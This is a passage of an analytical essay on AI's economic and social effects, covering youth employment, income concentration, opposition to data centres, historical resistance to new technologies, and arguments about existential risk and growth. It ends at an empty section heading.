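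Employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. The fall was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves. This pattern fits the distinction between tools and robots in the chair factory, and it is hard to explain if AI has nothing to do with the fall.

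France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, combined official hiring records with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, firms' hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts had fallen by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations by March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. In the exposed occupations, that meant about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But the number of young people whose permanent contracts ended also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Total headcount at firms that used AI intensively was not clearly different from that at other firms.

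These figures show how young people can lose opportunities without anyone losing a job. If a firm with 100 employees replaces everyone who leaves, a fall in departures from 20 to 15 a year cuts its openings by a quarter, while its headcount stays at 100. People may be staying in their jobs because AI has made other jobs scarce or because the economy is weak, and the French figures can't separate the two causes.

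Canadian studies have found less evidence that AI is affecting employment. Statistics Canada's latest study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette warned that the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States made any effect of AI hard to isolate. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that almost 90 percent of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

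Yet the Bank of Canada, using the country's labour force survey, found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others. Workers already in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The Canadian results may differ partly because a survey of total employment can easily miss a change that affects only new openings.

The main rival explanation for the American pattern is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and hit industries such as technology that rely on borrowing and investment. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* makes this case against an earlier version of the Stanford study. The argument has become less convincing since, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. Education is harder to rule out, because the gap shrinks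 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of schooling. They don't claim to have measured AI's effect, and their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), acknowledges that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, and the 19 percent figure is better read as an upper estimate for the whole country. Firms have done better, as have the older staff who kept their jobs and gained a capable AI tool.

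### Who owns the gains

Income that doesn't go to workers goes mostly to the owners of capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that workers received about 64 percent of American business output in 2000 and 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall happened before language models existed, so AI can't have caused that part, though it may continue the trend. Economists variously blame trade, weaker unions, very large firms and changes in how statisticians count software. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues expect in *Agentic Inequality* (2026) that agents able to run whole business processes could move more income from labour to capital.

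AI wealth has so far come mainly from rising share prices, and few people own many shares. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90 percent of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold about 1 percent. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of these holdings, the richest tenth would gain about $690,000 per household and the poorer half about $1,500. Pension funds spread the gains somewhat further. A stock market crash could erase these gains. Most of Z.ai's market value, for example, depended on profits it had not yet made.

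Share prices also don't include the value people get from AI without paying much for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that American users would want an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, many times what AI companies then earned from them. People's answers to such questions are rough, but free chatbots clearly spread some benefits widely, much as cheap cloth did.

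Lower prices would spread the gains from AI more widely. But in a survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to raise productivity and slightly reduce employment over the next three years without significantly lowering their selling prices. If the firms are right, the gains will go first to profits or to the employees who remain.

Computing power has fewer owners than company stock does. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China have over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. In a 2025 study, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent and China 15 percent. They also found that the share owned by companies, rather than governments or universities, had doubled from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so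 the exact percentages are uncertain.

The history of the cotton gin is a reason for some caution about what this concentration means. Any competent blacksmith could copy Eli Whitney's gin, and Whitney made little money from the patent. Wide access to the machine did nothing for the enslaved people in the fields, because the profits went to those who owned them and the land. Open AI models could likewise be free to download while most of the profit goes to whoever has the chips, data or customers.

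Sharp and colleagues distinguish access to agents from the quality of those agents and the number a person can run. The number can matter a great deal. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are in a legal dispute, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of finding the decisive precedent. The tenant's single agent will probably miss it. If the landlord runs 50 agents that search independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one finds it. In practice, similar agents tend to repeat each other's work, so the advantage would be smaller. Cheap agents could also help poorer people more than rich ones, for example by filling in benefit forms that many applicants now struggle to complete.

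### Who bears the harms

How much displacement harms workers depends on how easily they can find other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women's jobs are on average more exposed to AI than men's. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, whose work Brookings cites, combined exposure with workers' savings, age, skills and local job market, and estimated that about 6 million American workers are both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt. Most of them are women in clerical and administrative jobs. A software engineer may be equally exposed but usually has more savings and more employers to choose from. The French Treasury notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they wanted anyway, so not everyone whose employer blames AI belongs in these figures.

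Surveillance falls most heavily on people the authorities already watch. In China, that includes people in districts with unrest, where police bought more facial recognition technology. In the United States, the technology's known errors have mostly hurt Black people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 because software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. In 2019, the US government's standards institute tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Developers have since reduced such errors, but greater accuracy does not protect dissidents whom the police identify correctly.

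Sexual deepfakes, or fake sexual images and videos of real people, mostly target women and girls. How quickly platforms remove them has depended on the law. In a 2024 experiment, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nudity without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. Nagar and Eaves attribute such differences to American law, which protected copyright but had no matching rule for privacy. Congress passed one in 2025, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Image generators became far more capable in the years before that law, and victims suffered most of the harm from the delay.

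### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They add that it could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large-scale job losses among the risks (Fortune, 2026). They say economists, policymakers and technology leaders should build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

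Within days almost 2,000 people had signed the statement, from the left-leaning economist Paul Krugman to the conservative historian Niall Ferguson (Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026)). They could agree partly because it uses "may" and "could" and proposes no particular tax or law. Acemoglu, who expects AI to take over few jobs soon, signed alongside people who expect rapid change. The statement is good evidence that leading economists no longer assume that gains will be shared, but it doesn't identify which institutions would make that happen.

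Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may allow only a few years. Time helps if a government spends it on schools, sewers or new laws, or if older workers can retire before their trade disappears. Faster change makes it harder for governments to act in time and leaves older workers no chance to retire first, so Korinek's worry is reasonable. But slower change would not guarantee a fair transition, since having decades did little to help the handloom weavers.

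### If labour stops being scarce

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people stayed employed and earned more after earlier waves of technology because human abilities are so general. When machines took over weaving, a weaver's children could learn to drive trains or keep accounts. This history is somewhat reassuring as long as machines leave valuable work that only people can do.

Partial automation can even make that work more valuable. Suppose a service takes ten hours of labour and sells for $300, and a worker earns $30 an hour. AI then does nine of the ten hours at almost no cost, so each worker can complete ten times as many jobs. If customers want that many and the price falls only to $100, the remaining hour of human work could earn up to $100. If AI later learns to do that hour for $5, customers have no reason to pay a person more than $5 for it. Wages could rise for years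 as automation advanced, then fall abruptly when it was complete.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh found the same possibility in a formal model, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Wages can keep rising if there are always more complex tasks that machines can't yet do. If there is a limit to what people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than new investment creates work for them. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is less pessimistic about wages. In his model, they settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a person, which need not be low if computing power has other valuable uses. But labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero, because the economy grows with computing power while the number of people doesn't.

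Horses show what can happen to workers when nobody needs their labour. As tractors and lorries replaced horses and mules in the United States, their number fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The comparison with human workers is limited because people own property and can vote for a share of what machines produce, though workers who aren't needed may also lose political leverage.

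If AI replaced most labour, the arithmetic of sharing the gains would be quite easy. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60. AI doubles income to 200 but cuts workers' share to 20 percent, so they get 40 and owners get 160. A 12.5 percent tax on owners' income, paid to workers, would restore the 20 they lost. A 50 percent tax would give workers 120 and leave owners with 80, so both groups would have twice their original income.

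Whether a state would collect the tax and pay it out is much less certain. Oil states are the closest evidence, because oil brings in a lot of money with few workers. Norway saved its oil income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In Equatorial Guinea, which has had the same president since 1979, oil raised average income to among the highest in Africa while much of the population stayed poor. Two countries prove little, but they suggest that institutions would matter more for sharing the gains once employers no longer had to compete for workers.

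Norway could also tax its oil because the oil was in its own waters. A country whose workers lose their jobs to AI that runs in American or Chinese data centres might have no such income to tax. When British mills began to export cheap yarn, Indian hand spinners lost their livelihoods, and nobody taxed the mills' profits to support them.

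## Whether unequal gains provoke resistance that slows capability

People who lose their bargaining power at work can still vote, sue, protest or refuse to have a data centre next door. If AI developers need something that these people can withhold, unfairness could eventually slow capability itself. The argument is a chain with three links:

1. People who bear AI's costs without sharing its gains resist it.
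2. Their resistance deprives developers of land, power, data, permits or the legal freedom to train models.
3. Capability then grows more slowly than it otherwise would.

Unequal gains can provoke resistance that does not slow AI capability. If one town rejects a data center, the developer may build it in the next county. A lawsuit can cost an AI lab a billion dollars without delaying a model.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

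The best evidence for the first link comes from data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures about data centres in 10 American states on 3 November 2026. The industry lost 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including 17 full or partial bans, and rejected 13 that favoured them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nine of its 40 defeats were not legally binding.

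The ballot results exaggerate national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project. But opposition is still broad. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes anger over the AI boom that cuts across party lines.

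Voters worried about electricity and water supplies, the loss of land, noise from cooling systems and strain on the grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists energy bills, local control and AI's effect on the economy. Some of these concerns are about fairness. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that utility customers, not the developer, pay for network improvements. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centres create a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries.

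Noise is a different kind of complaint, since a neighbour may object to it even if the owner shares the profits fairly. The measures reflect both motives. Perry, Ohio, sought better terms by voting to make developers who want certain tax breaks give the community financial guarantees, but outright refusals were much more common.

Most of the opponents are also people who live near the sites, not people who have lost work to AI. The clearest losers so far are young people who can't get a first office job, and they have less to withhold. Hollywood's writers, who have a strong union, won limits on studios' use of AI after a five-month strike in 2023, but their contract didn't stop anyone from training a model. Unequal gains therefore explain part of the resistance, and the people with the strongest grievance don't always have the power to act on it.

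### How much building the opposition has stopped

Several groups count the data center projects that local opposition has held up. Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, published its first-quarter figures in *Q1 2026*, and its second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a count by the climate company Relae. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses the news site's own survey of officials, filings and local media.

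| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |

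Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks its own totals are too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. It counted at least $260 billion of cancellations in 2026 by early October. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI during the year. Comparing the two figures would tend to overstate how much of that spending opponents stopped, because developers would have spread the cancelled spending over several years and the cancellation totals don't subtract projects that moved to another site.

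Power capacity is a better measure than money of how much opposition slows data centre growth. Opponents stopped at least 25 projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, and the 2025 projects would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). S&P Global expected the power demand of US data centres to rise by about 18 gigawatts in 2026, or 28 percent, to 82.3 gigawatts. The capacity cancelled in 2025 equals about a quarter of that increase, and the amount cancelled in 2026 is probably much larger.

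Many of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that opponents mostly stop early proposals with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. In Texas, for example, developers had asked for more than 410 gigawatts of connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for sites that the biggest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for shared sites. Uptime Institute (2026) also found that cancellations typically come very early.

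Opposition can also delay a serious project. Oracle expected to deliver capacity at a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027. The site needed a gas pipeline, but the state's land office refused the pipeline a route and environmental groups intervened in the federal review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to have its first power in 2029.

Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such forecasts, and this one came out in June, before New York and Texas paused approvals. The forecast covers only 2026, but they point out that more than four years can pass between buying land and opening a data centre. If a town refuses a site in 2026, the effect on capacity may not appear until about 2030, so steady building today is weak evidence that the opposition has failed.

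### Pauses, bills and lawsuits

In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data centres. The order lasts up to a year and covers sites that can draw at least 50 megawatts, but it exempts those whose applications for certain permits were already complete, as Randolph (2026) explains in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState.

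The Texas pause on data centre approvals was short. Governor Greg Abbott, who had signed a 20-year tax exemption for data centres in 2015, ordered it in August while seeking re-election. It could delay about 300 large projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Abbott lost on 3 November, and within two weeks the state was issuing environmental permits again (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa had predicted this and called for permanent laws instead.

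Attempts to restrict AI development directly have had less effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it.

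Copyright owners have tried to withhold data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, websites had barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used collection of web text. Models kept improving, partly because developers already had copies and could buy or generate more data.

In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. Days before announcing the settlement, it had raised $13 billion from investors. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because it had no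 evidence the training took place there.

Litigation has hurt small companies more than the leading laboratories. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that was building an AI tool for legal research, closed in 2021 because it couldn't afford to defend itself against the publisher Thomson Reuters. Copyright has so far mainly raised the price the leading laboratories pay for data, though that could change if an appeal court ruled that training itself is unlawful.

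### Luddites, reactors and modified crops

Some opponents of earlier technologies succeeded far more than others. The Luddites' revolt is the clearest case of resistance to unfairness. In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing stocking frames, which their trade had used for two centuries. They objected mainly to employers who cut pay and used untrained workers to make shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled workers who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked machines that replaced them.

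The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The machines spread despite the resistance. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites a contemporary claim that the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817.

Resistance has sometimes slowed the use of a technology even when the state punished the resisters. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England destroyed threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The state hanged 19 people and transported hundreds to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in *Captain Swing* (1969) that farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Labour was so cheap that a threshing machine saved a farmer little, whereas an AI laboratory would lose far more by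 giving up a training run.

Cost and danger both slowed the growth of nuclear power. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 came after orders had collapsed, but it led to stricter safety rules that made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and Italy closed its reactors. Germany sped up its exit after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut its last three reactors in 2023.

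Reactor construction moved elsewhere. China had 13 reactors at the end of 2010 and more than 55 by 2025, but that didn't fully make up for the slowdown in the West. The world's reactors produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006, although total electricity generation had grown by more than half.

Europeans who opposed genetically modified crops feared for their health and the environment. The fear spread soon after British ministers admitted in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, which the ministers had long called safe. Fairness also mattered, because the first modified crops benefited seed companies and farmers, while shoppers saw a possible risk and no gain. Surveys by George Gaskell and colleagues found that Europeans accepted genetic engineering more readily in medicine, where the benefit was obvious.

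The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and its farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize planted mostly in Spain. Farmers elsewhere, mainly in the Americas, plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops, and Europe imports modified soya to feed its animals. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

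| | What did most of the work | Where people resisted | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Unfairness | Machines spread within years | Machines spread |
| Nuclear power | Cost and danger | Building slowed or stopped for decades | China kept building |
| Modified crops | Danger, with no benefit to shoppers | Farmers grew almost none | Farmers adopted them widely |

Three cases can't establish a rule, but fear of danger seems to have stopped more technology than anger at unfairness did. The opponents of reactors and modified crops also had advantages the Luddites lacked. They could vote, regulators could refuse permission, and their countries could use coal, gas or ordinary maize instead. Today's opponents of data centres can vote too, so the Luddites' defeat is a poor guide to their chances. Some have still turned to violence. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*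 reports that somebody shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house 13 times and left a note opposing data centres.

### Why capability might grow anyway

Governments that fear a rival may override local opposition. President Trump called the Texas data centre pause a mistake (Jones, 2026, *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*) and said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). In 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up federal permits and offer federal land. France similarly built more than fifty nuclear reactors despite large protests because it wanted to depend less on imported oil.

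Developers can also build abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that getting power quickly affects the returns on a data centre much more than cheap energy or tax breaks do, so a country that approves sites fast could attract projects that others delay. OpenAI's partners are building a large site in Abu Dhabi, where residents can't put a ban on the ballot. But the United States controls exports of the chips they need, and opposition is spreading abroad. Data Center Watch has found similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

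Opposition to data centres might slow the spread of AI before it slows capability. Better algorithms reduce the need for data centres, and Kaplan's account of recent Claude models suggests that these algorithms have contributed more than extra computing. If computing ran short, laboratories could also raise prices or limit customers' use while training continued, although lost revenue would eventually leave less money for research.

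### How long a delay would count

A loss of sites causes a smaller delay than one might expect, because the other inputs keep growing. Suppose opposition leaves every laboratory with a share s less computing than it would otherwise have, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The delay is then:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

With g at 11.25, the product of Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, the delays are:

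| Share of computing lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | Half a month |
| 25% | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 3.4 months |
| 90% | 11.4 months |

These estimates are low because they assume that algorithms improve as fast as before, even though researchers need computing power to improve them. Still, opponents would have to block far more than they have so far to delay frontier AI by a year.

Delays of less than three months would prove little, because Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year and a three-point revision to one model's score equals two and a half months of progress. A delay of three to twelve months that researchers could trace to refusals of sites, data or permits would show that public consent affects the pace of progress. It would be reasonable to say that capability depends on consent if the world's best models fell at least a year, or about 14 points, behind the earlier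 trend and stayed there.

To show that resistance slows capability, researchers would have to find a delay at the global frontier, since Chinese models trail American ones by only four to nine months. If opposition held back American laboratories for a year while Chinese ones continued, the Chinese laboratories would take the lead and the frontier would be delayed by less than a year. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, growth in computing will probably slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build, which could happen even without local opposition.

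No such delay is visible yet. The best models of November 2026 were ahead of the earlier trend. Because sites take years to build, the votes of 2026 will have their main effect, if any, between about 2028 and 2030.

People might resist data centres because of noise or danger rather than unfairness, so even a long delay would not prove that capability depends on justice. Developers could help distinguish these motives by offering some towns lower electricity bills or a share of a site's revenue. If those towns accepted data centres that similar towns without the offer refused, unfair terms were probably the main obstacle. If they refused anyway, sharing the gains would do little to speed up building.

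## Whether capability growth without better governance ends in catastrophe

A catastrophe could stop AI progress permanently, whereas local opposition might delay it by months. Some philosophers accept that capability can grow for years under poor institutions but deny that this can last. In their view, each gain in power increases the harm that an accident, a war or a malicious person could do, so a society whose governance doesn't keep up is relying on luck to avoid catastrophe.

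The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has been in danger since the first atomic test in July 1945, when its power began to outgrow its wisdom. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next century. He estimates the chance of such a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at one in ten, and from all natural causes together at one in ten thousand. The estimate for natural causes is better supported, because humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years. The estimate for AI is a personal judgement, with no similar record to support it.

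### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

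1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade.

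Suppose that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today, and no threat of punishment would deter them all. Physics happens to make bombs difficult to build, but nobody knew that before doing the research. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

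| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each do slight harm for a small gain | Much more severe global warming |
| 0 | A hidden danger surprises even well-coordinated developers | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

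Advanced AI could plausibly create any of these. A model that helped amateurs make a pathogen would be a type 1 danger, and a military race to deploy unreliable systems would be type 2a. Better domestic policing might prevent the first but would do little about the second, because stopping a military race requires agreement between states.

Bostrom's general remedy is therefore both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In one scenario, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

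Such a system could also entrench tyranny. Bostrom concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and the newsletter essay *AI acceleration* describes his "world in chains" as a global regime whose surveillance and indoctrination make resistance impossible. Suppose that total surveillance would cut the yearly risk of devastation from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as devastation should accept the system only if it raises the yearly risk of such tyranny by less than 0.9 percentage points, and nobody knows how to estimate that increase.

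The objection is weaker against narrower measures that Bostrom also mentions, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and limiting synthetic DNA to a few closely monitored suppliers. These would help only with particular dangers, but they don't require a government to watch everyone. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

### How yearly risks add up

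If δ is the risk of catastrophe in each year, and the yearly risks are small, the chance of surviving T years is approximately:

S(T) = e^(−(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T))

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the sum of all future risks is finite. A constant risk, however small, adds up to infinity, and a falling risk has a finite sum only if it falls fast enough. The table compares three invented cases that all start with a risk of 1 percent a year. In the first, governance never improves. In the second, better governance makes the risk each year 3 percent lower than it was the year before. In the third, improvement slows over time, so the risk halves in 33 years but takes another 67 to halve again.

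| Years | Constant risk | Risk falls 3 percent a year | Risk falls ever more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 77% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 73% | 63% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 72% | 40% |
| Forever | 0 | 72% | 0 |

The three cases are almost indistinguishable for the first decade. But if the steady improvement in the second case began 20 years late, the chance of surviving indefinitely would drop from 72 to 59 percent.

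The arithmetic supports the claim that capability can't keep growing without better governance, but only if the risk depends on governance. Better vaccines or better-designed models might also reduce the risk, and economists have tried to work out whether growth itself would lead to such safety improvements.

### Why faster growth might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology usually doesn't help long-term survival. Their first reason, which requires no theory of government, is that a faster-growing society spends less time at each dangerous stage if danger depends on which technologies exist.

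Suppose technology passes through three stages, in which the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, then 1 percent, then zero. At the ordinary pace, the first stage lasts 20 years and the second lasts 50, and doubling the pace shortens them to 10 and 25.

| | Ordinary pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the first 15 years | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 41% | 23% |

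Faster growth almost quadruples the risk over the first 15 years because the dangerous stage comes sooner, but it nearly halves the total risk. The total falls only if a safe stage exists. If the last stage carried even a small constant risk, catastrophe would eventually be certain at either pace.

Their second reason is that wealth might bring about the safe stage. In their model, yearly risk is a constant multiplied by A^α × x^β, where A is the most that people could consume with current technology and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for it or by banning dangerous products. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles A and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If people instead keep their old level of consumption, x halves, and the risk falls to 2 × (1/2)², or half its old level.

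A poor society accepts danger because it badly needs more consumption. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so a sensible planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. Risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. But unless doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half, risk falls too slowly and a catastrophe eventually happens even under the planner's best policy.

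This requires enormous effort. With the simulation's parameter values, each doubling of technology eventually raises consumption by 32 percent and cuts risk by 13 percent. After ten such doublings, people would consume 16 times as much, but less than 2 percent of what their technology allowed. In the simulation, today's risk is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

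### The assumption that drives the result

The second argument assumes that safety policy responds to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years, while policies and tools multiply risk by 1/(1 + t)² on a fixed timetable. The yearly risk is the product of the two, scaled in the following table to start at 10 percent.

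| Speed of technology | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| No growth (k = 0) | 91% | 90% |
| Slow growth (k = 0.5) | 84% | 82% |
| Fast growth (k = 1.5) | 16% | 0 |

Without better governance, faster growth is always more dangerous. The economists are optimistic about a society whose safety policy becomes much stricter as it gets richer, so their optimism doesn't apply to this case. They say that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

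Critics doubted from the beginning that wealth would produce such a response. Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper tied risk to consumption. A forum post called *Summary* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that technological growth is a more plausible cause of the worst risks. The 2024 version addresses this by making risk depend on technology. A 2019 forum discussion of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, contains an objection that is harder to answer, which is that fear of a rival can make states spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. If so, agreement between states matters more than wealth, and growth won't necessarily bring agreement.

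Developing a technology may also be dangerous, not just having it. Suppose a series of AI experiments takes ten years and carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, for a total of about 10 percent. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the experiments take five years at 2 percent, and the total stays the same. But if laboratories in a hurry also test less carefully, the yearly risk might quadruple to 4 percent, and the total would be about 20 percent. A permanent pause before the experiments would avoid this risk, but a delay of a few years would reduce it only if someone used the time to make the experiments safer.

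In their model, faster progress is more likely to lower this kind of risk when policy is good, because it justifies stricter precautions. They warn that the model overstates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure protects many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more carefully that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Above that rate, a society has to choose between consumption and safety. AI is especially likely to exceed that rate if its capability grows faster than the tools and rules for controlling it, since the argument for speed is about technology as a whole.

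### How much danger is worth accepting

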